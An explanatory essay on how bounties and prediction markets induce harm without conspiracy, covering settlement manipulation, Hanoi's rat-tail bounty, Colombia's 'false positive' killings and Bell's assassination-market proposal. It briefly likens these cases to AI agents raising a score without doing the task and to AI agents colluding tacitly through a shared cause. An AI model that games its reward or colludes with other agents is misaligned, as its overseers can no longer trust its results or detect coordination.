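# Harm coordinated by bounties, markets and reward pools without an agreement among the participants

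## What an incentive pool is and how it can direct people who never agree

An incentive pool is money, or some other reward, set aside for whoever brings about a stated outcome or correctly bets on it. Examples include a reward for finding a lost dog, the prize money in a design competition and the stakes on a horse race. Most such pools are harmless, but some reward harm, and they can do so without anything that looks like a conspiracy. A group that sets out to wreck a factory normally has to recruit, plan and divide the proceeds, which leaves a trail of messages and meetings for investigators to find. If somebody instead posts a large enough reward for the factory's closure, people who have never met can each decide to try to earn it.

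Colonial governments and armies have run such pools with public money. An assassination market would use anonymous bets to pay whoever correctly predicts the date of a named person's death. AI agents that compete for one score face similar incentives without any money involved.

### Four roles that strangers can share

Someone who hires a saboteur does most of the organising personally, from finding the money and picking the target to checking that the job was done. An incentive pool lets strangers split the work into four roles: funding the reward, choosing the target outcome, acting to produce it, and judging whether it occurred.

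A bounty is an open offer to pay anyone who delivers a specified result. One person or office usually funds the reward, specifies the result and judges whether it was delivered, leaving only the act itself to others. A betting market divides these roles among more parties. The bettors fund the pool, an exchange words the question, and a settlement source (a reading, report or vote) determines which side of the bet wins. None of the people involved in these roles has to want the outcome or know that anyone intends to bring it about.

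A bounty usually pays only the person who completes the task, so the people who pursue it are rivals. A bet instead pays everyone on the winning side, so one saboteur can make money for hundreds of strangers who did nothing.

### How an event contract works

The standard form of such a bet is the event contract, which pays a fixed sum, usually one dollar, if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. The law firm Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* gives the example of an exchange that lists a contract on whether more than 8 inches of snow will fall in New York City on a given day. A trader buys one for 75 cents. When ten inches fall, the buyer collects a dollar, for a profit of 25 cents, and the trader on the other side gets nothing. The buyer put in 75 cents of that dollar and the seller put in 25, so the losing side funds the winner's profit.

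A market in event contracts is called a prediction market because people read its prices as probabilities. At a price of 75 cents, someone who thinks the chance of heavy snow is 85% expects to gain by buying, and someone who thinks it is 60% expects to gain by selling. Their trades push the price towards something like a pooled estimate.

These markets were small until recently. US exchanges listed about five new event contracts a year between 2006 and 2020 and about 1,600 in 2025, according to *Prediction Markets* (2026), a request for public comment from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the two big platforms, Kalshi and Polymarket, together handled about $24 billion of trading a month.

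### When acting pays

Nobody on Dechert's imaginary exchange can make it snow, but people can influence the outcomes of many other events. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a proposed rule, gives this "potential for individuals to act in order to receive payout" as one reason to keep contracts on terrorism, assassination and war off American exchanges.

For a person who cares only about money, the decision comes down to one comparison. A person acts when the rise in the probability of payment, times the payment, exceeds the cost of acting, including expected punishment:

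(p₁ − p₀) × W > C + q × F

In this participation condition, p₀ is the chance of payment if the person does nothing, p₁ is the chance if they act, and W is the payment. C is the value of the effort and materials the act requires. The last term is the expected punishment, where q is the chance of getting caught and F is how much the person would lose if caught.

Suppose an employee spends $500 on 10,000 contracts, at 5 cents each, that will pay $10,000 in total if a product launch is late. If the chance of delay is 5%, the contracts are worth $500 on average, so the bet is about fair. But if the employee could sabotage the launch and raise that chance to 80%, the contracts would be worth $8,000 on average. The expected gain from sabotage is therefore $7,500, and sabotage is profitable if its full cost is lower than that.

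The risk of punishment can easily determine whether sabotage is profitable. Suppose the act itself costs nothing, and discovery would cost the employee $100,000 in lost pay and damages. Sabotage is still profitable at a 5% chance of discovery, when the expected punishment is $5,000, but not at 10%, when it is $10,000.

These figures ignore price movements. In a small market, an order for 10,000 contracts would push the price up while the employee was still buying, and other traders might suspect that the buyer knew about a delay and raise their asking prices. Either would cut the profit. The incentive is still a concern because delaying the launch takes the same effort whether the employee holds 10,000 contracts or 100,000, while at a fixed price the larger holding raises the gain to $75,000. The strength of the incentive therefore depends heavily on how large a bet the market can absorb.

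The winnings come from the people who sold the contracts. They put up 95 cents on each, $9,500 in all, because they thought the launch would be on time. Some of them may be the engineers working to meet the launch date.

People with money on a punctual launch may fight back. *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) models nearly the same case: employees trade on whether a project will meet its deadline, and each can shift the odds, though larger shifts take disproportionately more effort. Traders work towards the outcome they bet on, so their efforts partly offset each other but do not generally cancel out. If two traders are equally cautious, the one whose estimate is closer to 50% pushes harder, because a given push moves a middling probability further. (In the paper's model, a push that raises a 50% chance to 73% raises a 5% chance only to about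 12.5%.) When the market expects a punctual launch, the trader closer to 50% is the pessimist, and the net push is towards delay.

That net push is limited. In the two-trader model, if the evidence favours a project, the push never makes the market price imply that the project will probably fail, so a jump from 5% to 80% would need a saboteur nobody was working against. But Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that helping a project takes as much effort as hurting it by the same amount, which seems generous because one person can usually delay a launch more easily than speed it up.

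Ottaviani and Sørensen had no data on how much of this happens, but Dai and colleagues do, for bets on whether the price of Bitcoin will rise over the next five minutes. A trader who holds such a contract on Polymarket can shift the closing price by buying or selling Bitcoin in the last seconds. This pays when the gain on the contract exceeds the cost of the Bitcoin trade, which is the participation condition again. In August 2026 Polymarket stopped settling on a single closing price and began using an average, which in its final form covered 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds moved the result only a sixth as far. The 921 accounts that Dai and colleagues had classed as manipulators made $7.4 million from manipulated rounds in the 79 days before the change and $8,000 in an equally long period after it.

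Those two figures somewhat overstate the difference, because Dai and colleagues selected the accounts by profit, without observing anyone's intent, and accounts chosen for past winnings tend to do worse afterwards anyway. But selection by profit cannot explain why the bursts of last-second Bitcoin trading also largely disappeared. People mostly stopped acting when p₁ − p₀ shrank.

The CFTC proposal distinguishes contracts by the same quantity. The Commission tends to accept contracts on the final score of a game, which depends on many players, and to reject contracts on a specific pitch by a specific pitcher, who can decide the outcome alone. It likewise distinguishes a contract on an area's crime rate over a long period from one on a particular crime. This is a sensible defence against a lone actor, but it is weaker against many people who each influence the outcome slightly, if their effects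 add up.

### Agreement, tacit coordination and separate responses to one payment

People's efforts to bring about an outcome can add up whether or not they have an agreement. For example, three engineers at the same firm might each hold 10,000 of the contracts that pay out if a launch is late. Working slowly would cost each of them $2,000, including the expected punishment. If all three slowed down, the chance of delay would rise from 5% to 80%.

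They might talk it over and agree to miss their deadlines. This is explicit collusion, in which participants communicate and agree to act together.

They might also never discuss it. Suppose each engineer's slowness adds 25 percentage points to the chance of delay, whatever the other two do. Each then gains $2,500 by slowing down, at a cost of $2,000, and does so without considering the others. The three behave alike because each responds independently to the same offer.

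In a variant of this example, the firm can cover for one slow engineer with overtime but not for three. The first to slow down raises the chance of delay only from 5% to 10%, the second raises it to 40% and the third to 80%. An engineer who expects the others to work normally would gain only $500 by slowing down, so doesn't do it. An engineer who expects both of the others to be slow would gain $4,000, so slows down too. If all three slow down on that expectation, the result is tacit coordination, meaning matching behaviour that each participant finds profitable given the others' behaviour, without an agreement.

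The last two situations differ in whether a person would still have acted if nobody else had. This is hard to see from outside, because in all three versions the firm observes three slow engineers and a late product.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, note that people commonly distinguish explicit from tacit collusion by whether the parties communicate. They doubt that this distinction will work for AI agents, which may communicate in ways that look nothing like ours. They add that two AI agents' choices can match because of "a common cause or process" rather than any exchange between them. A posted reward is such a common cause for both people and software.

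### Degrees of awareness

The absence of an agreement does not make anyone innocent. The engineers who respond separately know perfectly well what they are doing. What a participant knows is a separate matter from how the participants coordinate, and it comes in four degrees:

- **Agreeing:** the person has an understanding with at least one other participant to bring about the harm.
- **Knowing:** the person has no such understanding, but knows that the act will help to bring about the harm.
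- **Suspecting:** the person has seen enough to guess at the harm and goes ahead without finding out.
- **Unwitting:** the person's act is a necessary part of a harm that they do not know about.

One scheme can involve several of these kinds of participant. In the original launch example, the saboteur is knowing. The colleagues who sold the contracts are unwitting, although their $9,500 makes the winnings possible. A clerk at the exchange who notices one account buying heavily on an obscure question and does nothing may well be suspecting.

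### Prices and rewards as focal points

When overtime can cover for any one engineer who slows down, money alone does not settle whether the engineers will slow down. Everyone working normally is stable, because no one gains by slowing down alone, but everyone working slowly is stable too. Which happens depends on what each engineer expects the others to do, and they are not talking to each other.

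The economist Thomas Schelling studied this kind of problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He informally surveyed students about where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City without arranging it beforehand. According to the American Economic Association, many chose noon under the clock at Grand Central Station. Schelling called such an answer a focal point, a solution that stands out enough for people to settle on it without communicating. The place only has to be the one each person expects the other to think of, and Grand Central was otherwise no better for meeting than many other places.

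A posted reward can do the same by singling out one target among all the products that disgruntled people might delay and all the officials they might attack. Everyone who reads the notice can assume that others have read it too. A public price also shows roughly how likely people think the outcome is. If contracts on a late launch rise from 5 cents to 40 over a week with no news, each engineer has some reason to think that others are already delaying the work.

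Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, a paper about elections rather than sabotage, argues that a market price turns scattered private guesses into common knowledge, because everyone sees the price and knows that everyone else sees it. Nechepurenko expects a price to steer behaviour most when it is widely visible and credible, when its moves last, and when people are trying to coordinate under uncertainty. Polymarket's contract on a Trump victory in 2024 rose by about 11 cents after the June debate, but four hours later it was only 2 cents above its starting point. After the assassination attempt in July, it rose by about as much and stayed there. On Nechepurenko's account, the second rise should have influenced donors and journalists far more. This is a prediction from an index Nechepurenko devised, not a measurement of what donors or journalists did.

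The theoretical case is firmer. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) analyses a game in which two people, Alice and Bob, each cast a vote. A contract pays 1 if both vote yes, 0.5 if they split and 0 if both vote no. Before voting, Alice can move the contract's public price, which starts at 0.5, and then Bob can move it again if he turns up. An automated market maker pays them using a scoring rule, a formula based on the forecast and the outcome. Under the quadratic version, each earns the amount by which their move reduces the squared difference between the price and the contract's final payout.

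Say Alice moves the price to 0.75. Her best vote is then yes, and Bob can work that out. If Bob votes yes too and moves the price to 1, he removes an error of 0.25 and earns its square, 0.0625. If he votes no, the contract is worth 0.5, and he earns the same 0.0625 by moving the price back there. So 0.75 is the highest price at which joining Alice is no worse for Bob than opposing her. If she had moved the price to 0.9, Bob would have earned 0.01 by joining her and 0.16 by opposing her, so he would have voted no. By stopping at 0.75, she leaves Bob just enough profit to join her and earns 0.1875 herself.

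Chakraborty and Das call this outcome collusive, although the two players communicate only through a public price. It can occur even when Bob might not trade. In one case, where Alice thinks it 75% likely that Bob's own information favours yes, she still chooses 0.75 unless the chance of his staying away is above about 95%. The game is simplified, with two players who have equal power over the result and know the rules exactly. In a crowd, where each person has only a small influence on the outcome, inferring a partner's intentions from a price would be much harder.

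A rising price tempts newcomers to join in, but it also reduces what they can win. At 5 cents, $500 buys 10,000 of the contracts on a late launch, while at 40 cents it buys 1,250. A fixed bounty, by contrast, stays the same size until somebody collects it, however many people read about it. Some payment rules remove the incentive to sabotage altogether.

### Four questions for every case

A reward can produce harm with or without an agreement, so looking for an agreement is a poor place to start. Four other questions apply to every case: who paid, who acted, who knew, and what trace was left. In the case of the employee who sabotaged the product launch alone, the colleagues who sold the contracts paid, only the employee acted or knew, and the traces were a trading record and some unusually late work.

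## Bounties that produced harm in Hanoi and Colombia

The funder of a bounty usually wants something hard to observe, such as fewer rats or a weaker guerrilla army, and so pays for something a clerk can count. This works as long as the easiest way to produce the countable result is to achieve the intended one. If there is an easier way, some people will find it, much as AI agents can raise a score without doing the task.

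### Rat tails in Hanoi

In 1902, during a global plague pandemic, the French colonial government in Hanoi paid residents to kill rats, whose fleas spread the disease. Officials did not want to handle thousands of carcasses, so they paid about a cent for each severed tail. *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt* (Vann and Clarke, 2018) reports that tails arrived in large numbers, and then officials began to notice live rats without tails. Some hunters were cutting off the tail and letting the rat go so that it could breed. Others brought rats in from outside the city. After inspectors found people farming rats on the outskirts, the government stopped paying.

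A hunter earned one payment for a dead rat but could keep a live female and collect payments for the tails of her litters. Killing rats, the purpose of the scheme, therefore used up the hunters' source of income. Anyone could work this out from the payments on offer, so nobody had to organise the fraud. The farms presumably also increased the risk of plague, for the farmers as much as for the French.

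There is good evidence that the bounty existed and that people cheated, but weaker evidence of how many did. The documents that Vann and Clarke reprint include a colonial newspaper, a settler's memoir and an official report, which means much of the story comes from the people being cheated. Nobody knows how many tails came from farmed or released rats. In Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*, Vann calls the episode "a story of the supposedly powerless outsmarting the powerful", which is plausible but partly a guess about motives.

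Economists more often tell this story about cobras. In that much better-known version, a British bounty on snakes in colonial Delhi led people to breed them. The economist Horst Siebert popularised it in a 2001 book. It is much less well documented than the Hanoi case, and retellings rarely cite any record from the time.

### What Colombia's army rewarded

In Colombia a century later, the army measured its results by the number of guerrillas killed. Álvaro Uribe won the presidency in 2002, after peace talks with the country's largest guerrilla group, the FARC, collapsed. He expanded the army and strengthened its incentives to fight. Over the next six years, soldiers murdered thousands of civilians and reported them as guerrillas killed in combat, often after placing weapons on the bodies. Colombians call these killings "false positives".

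According to *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020), the first rewards were informal. Soon after Uribe took office, soldiers who reported kills began to receive leave, medals, training courses and promotions. One soldier told a UN investigator that his unit would get 15 days of leave for a killing, and that soldiers tried to "earn" time off as important holidays approached.

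On November 17, 2005, Colombia's defence ministry put rewards in writing with Directive 29, a secret schedule of payments for killing or capturing members of armed groups, seizing weapons and sharing information. The payments were in principle for civilian informants, but the directive did not exclude soldiers, and some soldiers collected them. No superior had to authorise an operation in advance, and soldiers could justify a killing with intelligence gathered afterwards.

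The directive also limited the number of rewards for top guerrilla leaders to 15, but set no limit for low-ranking fighters. The missing limit was probably the directive's most dangerous feature, even though the reward for each low-ranking fighter was smaller, because it is much easier to pass off a murdered farm worker as an anonymous recruit than as a famous commander.

In Hanoi, an official at least had to look at a rat's tail before paying the bounty, whereas in Colombia the unit that did the killing also wrote the report used as evidence for its reward. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an economists' rule against paying for performance when one person "both diagnoses and cures the problem", and observe that Colombia did almost exactly what the rule warns against.

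### How many people died

Colombia created the Special Jurisdiction for Peace (JEP), a transitional court, under its 2016 peace agreement with the FARC. In February 2021 the court announced that soldiers had unlawfully killed at least 6,402 people between 2002 and 2008 to present them as combat deaths (JEP, 2021). The judges called that figure a "provisional universe" of victims in *Auto OPV 305* (JEP, 2024), an order on the national phase of the inquiry.

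The court has since published larger totals for a longer period. *Colombia’s JEP increases number of ‘false positive’ killings to 7,837* (Dorado Suaza, 2026) reports that the April 2026 total of 7,837 covers 1990 to 2016, and that the court's president expected it to rise as perpetrators confessed to killings that nobody had investigated. By November it was 7,961. *Expresidente Uribe reaccionó a 7.837 falsos positivos y arremetió contra Iván Cepeda* (Panza, 2026) reports Uribe's objection that the new count "includes years in which I was not president". He is right about the dates, so the new totals do not correct the 6,402, which remains the court's figure for the years when the rewards were strongest.

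The judges have established when, where and how 2,702 people died in 1,625 events from 2002 to 2008. This third number is smaller because it requires more proof. The deaths peaked in 2007, at 856.

The strongest evidence that reported kills were a poor measure of military success comes from Colombia's Caribbean coast. The JEP (2025) examined a representative sample of 796 combat kills that 19 military units there reported between 2002 and 2008, and found that 604 of them, almost 76%, were unlawful killings.

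### Colonels, generals and weak courts

Acemoglu and colleagues begin with a model of an officer who can put effort into fighting guerrillas or into killing civilians and disguising them. Superiors see only the total of reported kills. In the simplest version, where neither activity affects the cost of the other and no civilians die by accident, the officer chooses:

effort on fighting guerrillas = πs / k₁

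effort on killing civilians = πsα / k₂

Here s is the strength of the reward and π is how much the officer cares about it, for instance because a promotion is near. The two k terms reflect how quickly each kind of effort becomes burdensome. α runs from 0 to 1 and measures how easily a murder passes as a combat kill, which depends on how weak the local courts are.

A stronger reward leads officers, especially ambitious ones, to put more effort into both fighting guerrillas and killing civilians. Weak courts increase only the killing of civilians. This difference helps test the excuse that civilians died by accident because the army was fighting harder. If all the civilian deaths were accidents, officers in places with weak courts would have had more reason to fight, since their accidental victims would count as successes, and guerrilla deaths should have risen there too.

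Acemoglu and colleagues used brigade commanders' rank to measure their ambition. The army nearly tripled in size during the decade and ran short of generals, so it put colonels in charge of brigades. Promotion from colonel to general is the hardest step in a Colombian officer's career, so a colonel had more to gain from a high body count than a general did.

Their data cover 893 municipalities from 2000 to 2010. The data on killings come from CINEP, a Jesuit research centre that gathers press reports and accounts from local clergy. The researchers reconstructed the ranks of brigade commanders from newspapers and archived versions of the army's website. They measured the weakness of local courts by the share of complaints against public officials that concerned judicial officials between 1995 and 1999.

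The average municipality had 0.010 false-positive incidents a year before 2003, 0.132 from 2003 to 2008 and 0.007 afterwards. Incidents in which the army killed real guerrillas or paramilitaries barely changed when the rewards began, rising from 0.41 to 0.44.

False positives rose more in municipalities where colonels commanded a larger share of the brigades and in those where the courts were weak. Genuine kills did not rise where the courts were weak, which is evidence against the explanation that the false positives were accidents. In the year before the rewards began, false positives were not already rising faster in either kind of municipality than elsewhere.

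The estimated effects are modest. The sample contains 1,181 false-positive deaths. There would have been about 72 fewer (6%) if generals had commanded every brigade, and about 112 fewer (9.5%) if every municipality had had the best courts on the study's measure. Either change would have altered the number of genuine kills by about 2% or less.

These percentages describe the effect that better courts or less ambitious commanders would have had while the rewards stayed in place, not the effect of the rewards themselves. Incidents rose thirteenfold across the country, but the rewards applied everywhere at once, so the comparison between municipalities cannot show how much of the rise they caused. The case that the rewards caused most of it rests on the timing and on what soldiers and officers have said since.

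Acemoglu and colleagues say that their estimates are not causal. The result for courts is more robust than the one for colonels. When they let each municipality follow its own trend, the estimate for courts hardly changed, while the one for colonels shrank by 30 to 50% and in some versions was no longer statistically significant. Colonels also led fewer than 1% of brigades in 2003 and 2004, so their ambition cannot explain how the rise began. The researchers knew where each killing happened, but not which brigade did it.

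Colonels' share of commands roughly doubled after 2008, while false positives almost disappeared. This suggests that the killings weren't due to colonels' inexperience or weaker discipline alone.

A bigger worry is that the data miss many deaths. CINEP's records include 1,181 over eleven years, while the court counted 6,402 over seven. If killings went unreported most often where courts were weak, the true effect of weak courts was probably larger than the estimate.

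The rewards do not seem to have improved security either. Guerrilla and paramilitary attacks did not fall in the municipalities with more colonels. Complaints about judicial officials rose there as a share of all complaints, which would make sense if officers were undermining the courts that might investigate them. The finding about complaints is less certain, because it depends partly on how the researchers treat a few extreme observations.

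### A national incentive and local conspiracies

Within a single unit, Colombia is a poor example of harm without agreement. The killers knew what they were doing, and a killing required several people to find a victim, shoot him, supply a weapon and sign a false report.

The courts have documented this in detail for the La Popa artillery battalion in northern Colombia. Radio Santa Fe's *JEP confirma sanciones propias impuestas a 12 exintegrantes del Batallón 'La Popa'* (2026) reports that an appeal ruling upheld sanctions on 12 former members, in a case with 135 victims in 77 events between 2002 and 2005. All 12 had admitted responsibility. In October 2026 the JEP sentenced a former commander of the battalion to six years and three months, holding him responsible as a superior, according to Radio Santa Fe's *JEP dicta sentencia contra excomandante del Batallón La Popa de Valledupar* (2026).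 The Comisión Colombiana de Juristas' *Boletín 90*, a lawyers' commentary on the court's first sentence for such killings, points to institutional incentives and to commanders who helped plan, carry out and conceal the killings.

Radio Santa Fe's *JEP identifica a 10 generales retirados del Ejército como máximos responsables* (2026) summarises the JEP's national ruling of November 2026, which offers an explanation for why so many units did the same thing. The early killings had several causes, including local ties to paramilitary groups, hostility to supposed guerrilla sympathisers and pressure for results. Between 2005 and 2008, a "de facto policy" made the number of combat kills the main indicator of success, and the practice spread across the country. Those four years account for 2,077 of the 2,702 deaths the judges have established in detail.

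Battalions in the north and south faced the same reward, and each could form its own conspiracy to collect it without an understanding with the other. The conspirators were also rivals. A colonel who confessed to 57 killings said that his brigade's commander, who wanted it to rank first among brigades in guerrillas killed, set targets and forced out or moved officers who missed them.

Conspiracies are normally hard to start because the organiser has to find willing people, arm them and trust them to keep quiet. An army unit already has the people and the weapons, and a chain of command that makes refusal difficult. In the participation condition, C was low for anyone with no moral objection, and q, the chance of getting caught, was also low. The UN investigator Philip Alston, whom Acemoglu and colleagues quote, reported estimates that as many as 98.5% of alleged killings by the security forces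 went unpunished.

Even so, time off alone looks like too small a reward. A 1.5% chance of a 30-year prison sentence is an expected loss of about 164 days, while a killing earned 15 days of leave. Either soldiers thought the risk was practically zero, as Alston believed, or they were motivated largely by promotions, money and fear of their commanders.

Commanders could start all this without ordering a particular murder. In July 2026 a retired general accepted that the pressure and incentives he had imposed on subordinates contributed to 28 killings, according to El País' *General (r) admite ante la JEP responsabilidad por 28 falsos positivos* (2026). Another confirmed that he had handed out a hundred commendations for irregular kills, as Semana's *Falsos positivos* (2026) reports. The reward works the same way whether an officer in that position knew about the murders or suspected them and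 preferred not to check.

The national ruling names ten retired generals as among those most responsible, including Mario Montoya, who led the army from 2006 to 2008. Three of them, including Montoya, refuse to accept responsibility and face contested proceedings. The ruling is evidence that generals were involved, which the comparison of ranks might obscure.

Scholars disagree about whether the state had a policy, and Arias Henao concludes in a journal article on the court's work that it did not. The answer depends largely on what "policy" means. A government can have a policy of rewarding kills without having one of murdering civilians, and the reward can still lead to the murders.

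The battalions were also linked through their commanders. Brigade commanders stayed in post for about a year and a half on average, so they could take methods with them when they moved, and the JEP holds that senior commanders helped the practice spread. The incentive gave soldiers a reason to form local conspiracies, and the idea probably also spread between units through the hierarchy.

The killings left evidence that anyone could have checked without intercepting a conversation. Photographs showed victims with boots on the wrong feet, and forensic tests showed that guns in their hands had not been fired. Official figures implied that the state had killed, captured or demobilised more than 50,000 guerrillas between 2002 and 2007, although estimates put their strength at about 15,000.

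The practice collapsed after the press reported in 2008 that soldiers had abducted and murdered 22 men from Soacha, a town next to Bogotá. The government changed the reward rules, dismissed senior officers and created a special unit of prosecutors at around the same time, so it is hard to say which mattered most. The war was also becoming less intense. Incidents with genuine kills fell by 87% after 2008, compared with 95% for false-positive incidents.

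When General Jorge Arturo Salgado took over Brigade XI, where the colonel with 57 killings had served, he investigated why it had reported so many combat deaths. He confirmed irregularities in the reports and fired the colonel. As a result, the brigade's reported kills fell from 181 a year to 60.

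## Assassination markets, from the 1995 proposal to the 2026 Senate bill

Colombia's army rewarded deaths through a hierarchy that already had people and weapons. An assassination market would have neither, and would instead offer money for a death to anyone willing to collect it. The people who put up the money would never need to learn who collected it.

The idea came from the cypherpunks mailing list of the 1990s, whose members expected encryption to weaken governments. As Reason's *Markets in Assassination?* (2018) recounts, Tim May, a retired Intel engineer, raised it in September 1994 in his manifesto, *The Cyphernomicon*. May thought that most members of Congress had committed crimes deserving death, and wrote, "I will not be sorry to see anonymous assassination markets". He listed these markets among the things that untraceable money would make possible, along with bribery, insider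 trading and the sale of military secrets. Jim Bell, an anarchist who had studied at MIT, turned the idea into a political programme.

### What Bell proposed

In his essay *Assassination Politics* (1995–96), Bell imagined an organisation that would collect donations against named people and pay the total for each person to whoever correctly predicted the date of that person's death.

The prize is formally for a forecast, but hardly anyone can forecast the exact day of a death without helping to cause it. Bell's example is a 50-year-old with about 10,000 days left to live, so a date picked at random has roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. Someone who plans to kill the person that day has a far better chance. In the participation condition, p₀ is almost zero and p₁ is the killer's chance of success, so nearly the whole prize is a payment for killing.

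Bell's prediction format separates the donors from the killer. The donors would choose only a target and an amount, the killer would choose the date, and neither would have to contact the other. Bell compared this to the film *The Thomas Crown Affair*, in which a millionaire hires bank robbers who cannot identify him or each other.

Bell (1996) claimed in a message to the list that only the killer would know beforehand that a killing was going to happen. This is true in the narrow sense that donors would not know the date or the killer's name. But a person who gives money towards a prize for a named official's death knows what the prize is for. In terms of the degrees of awareness, most donors would be knowing participants, and none could plausibly be called unwitting.

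Bell also wrote that he had heard no serious argument that the system would be illegal. Federal law already made it a crime to use the mail or other interstate facilities to arrange a murder for payment, and a jury would probably not care that the payment was called a forecasting prize.

### Would the threat restrain officials?

Bell saw the system as a check on government. He meant it for officials who had violated people's rights and whom the courts would not punish because they had acted for the state. He cited the federal agents responsible for Ruby Ridge and Waco, two sieges in the early 1990s that ended in civilian deaths. On his libertarian principles, such officials had started the violence, so killing them was closer to defence than to aggression. He said he was not defending murder for hire in general, because the victim might have done nothing wrong.

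Bell calculated that if one American in a thousand gave $1 to see an official dead, the prize would be $250,000. He thought a prize that large would probably deter anyone above the level of county commissioner from staying in office.

He made the same argument about war. Leaders send ordinary people to die, he wrote, because targeting enemy leaders instead would make them targets too. A prize on a dictator's life would cost a few million dollars, whereas a war costs billions and kills millions of people. With no hostile leaders to fear, countries would not need large armies.

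Bell's scheme would be a poor restraint on officials, because a threat improves someone's conduct only if good conduct removes the threat. By Bell's own figures, the prize reaches $250,000 even if only one person in a thousand is unhappy with an official. Almost every national politician has that many enemies. A judge who acquits an unpopular defendant would be in as much danger as an agent who shoots an unarmed person, and perhaps more.

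Bell's prediction that nearly everyone would leave office more or less concedes that officials could not make themselves safe by behaving well. If they could, they would have no need to resign. He would not have minded, since he wanted "every government on the face of the earth, to come crashing down". But that is an argument for abolishing government, and readers who only wanted less abusive officials had no reason to accept it.

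### The replies on the cypherpunks list

Some of the list's members were appalled. One, a fellow anarchist, wrote that many anarchists oppose the state because they think its methods are evil, and that Bell was proposing to let everyone join "the immoral game of murdering those who annoy us". Bell reposted and answered the message in *Anonymous trashing of Assassination Politics* (1996). The critic also thought Bell had ignored people's ordinary wish to be safe from hit squads, and that headlines about the idea would discredit privacy technology as a whole.

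Bell replied that he could not keep anyone out of this game even if he wanted to. This undercuts the essay's moral defence, which depended on a list of guilty officials, because anyone could run a pool that targets people who are not on the list.

A more sympathetic reader, Robert Vincent, called it "a beautiful idea" but expected the authorities to shut down whoever tried it. Bell replied that the system was close to inevitable. He argued that someone would build it once good encryption, worldwide networks and digital cash existed, and that one such organisation anywhere could operate everywhere. Thirty years later all three technologies are in common use, but no assassination market is known to have paid for a death.

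The most useful criticism came from Bill Frantz, who sent the list five short objections in March 1996. Bell (1996) answered each of them. Frantz first objected that the system would mainly serve angry groups that wanted to silence a particular person. His example was a Texas atheist who had challenged school prayer and won. She held no office and had coerced nobody, but she had angered many people.

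Bell answered that one might as well say that a handgun is most useful to a robber. He said some bad people would benefit, but the rest of the population would benefit more in total. He gave no reason to expect this, and whether it is true depends on who would pay.

Frantz also doubted that a few deaths would frighten people who believed in their work. He asked whether tax officials were more like corporate consultants, who would presumably leave, or like soldiers, who often stay. Bell said that believing in a job is far easier when nobody is planning to kill you for it. His point is fair, but neither man had any evidence about how many would quit. They also disagreed about the price of a killing. Bell guessed that $1,000 would be enough to get some people killed and that killing others would take at least $100,000.

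### Would anyone pay, and would anyone collect?

Suppose 1,000 people each want an official dead and can spare $10. Together they could raise a $10,000 prize, but each gift would be only 0.1% of it. Each person can keep their $10 and hope the other 999 pay, which economists call free-riding.

Suppose the full $10,000 would raise the chance of a killing by 5 percentage points, which is generous to Bell, and that each gift contributes equally. A $10 gift would then add 0.005 of a percentage point, so it would be worth making only to a donor who valued the death at $200,000 or more. Most people who grumble about an official don't value it that highly, so the prize should stay close to zero.

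People give small sums to political campaigns, where the same arithmetic applies, because they are angry or want to be counted. Those motives might be enough for Bell's scheme, which needed only one person in a thousand to give a dollar. But unlike a campaign donor, someone who gives to a murder fund has to keep quiet about it and risks prison, which probably removes much of the satisfaction.

Free-riding is also a much smaller problem when a few people care intensely, and it disappears if one person is willing to pay the whole $10,000. So the objection is stronger against the case Bell cared about, an official whom millions of people mildly resent, than against Frantz's, a private person whom a small group hates. An assassination market that overcame free-riding would probably resemble murder for hire, with several people paying, more than a public verdict on government.

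If the pool is a betting market, someone has to take the other side of each bet. For example, an event contract might pay a dollar if a named person dies within a month and sell for 2 cents. The seller risks 98 cents to gain 2, and loses money on average if the chance of the death is above 2%. If a stranger suddenly wants thousands of these contracts, sellers have a reason to stop selling, and as they withdraw, a killer can win very little.

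Bell's design avoids this difficulty because his donors intend to lose their money. People who wanted the death could also deliberately take the losing side of a bet, but they would then effectively be donors, and the free-rider problem would return.

The objection about missing sellers is much weaker against markets in general than against a market that openly advertises a death, because a death can affect the price of a contract that isn't about death. Many people trade election contracts because they have views about the election, and they aren't thinking about killers when they set a price. These markets can absorb much larger bets than a market on a death could, and a candidate's death would move their prices.

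A killer also cannot be sure that the operator would pay. Neither the killer nor the donors could sue an operator who kept the prize, and the operator might be a police officer. If a killer thinks there is a 50% chance of payment, a $250,000 prize is worth $125,000 to him before counting the risk of prison. Donors cannot be sure where their money will go either.

Bell foresaw that people might not trust the operator to pay, and thought that proof of earlier payments would reassure everyone. But the first killer would have no earlier payments to check. Software can hold the stakes in place of an operator who might steal them, but somebody still has to judge whether the event happened, and that person can refuse to approve the payment.

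Frantz's fifth objection was that the target can also see the price. Friends and neighbours would protect someone with a price on her head, and television cameras would be on her all day, which would make her harder to kill. Reason makes a similar point in favour of public markets, which, unlike a private contract, at least warn the target.

Bell replied first that neighbours would worry about getting hurt in an attack, and so would want the killing to happen in a way that spared them. This seems an odd prediction, since frightened neighbours have a strong reason to call the police. His second reply was that donors could raise the prize. That is right in principle, but a larger prize needs more donors or larger donations, which makes free-riding worse.

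Bell could not have solved the problem by hiding the price, because a prize cannot restrain an official who doesn't know about it. The visibility that protects the target also harms them. A person may have to hire guards, move house or leave a job because of a prize that nobody ever tries to collect, and a count of deaths would not include this harm.

Frantz also objected that police would closely investigate anyone they could trace as having profited from a bet on the date of a death. Bell replied, "By whom will it be investigated?" He also expected the payment to be untraceable. His question makes sense only if the police have already stopped working, but that was supposed to be a result of the system, so it cannot also be a condition for starting it.

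### What happened when people tried it

In 2013 Forbes reported on Assassination Market, a website that was trying to crowdfund murders in bitcoin. It listed bounties on President Barack Obama, National Security Agency director Keith Alexander and Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke. The bounty on Bernanke was the largest. Reason calculated that it would have been worth just over $1 million at the bitcoin price of July 2018. The same coins had been worth less than a tenth as much in 2013.

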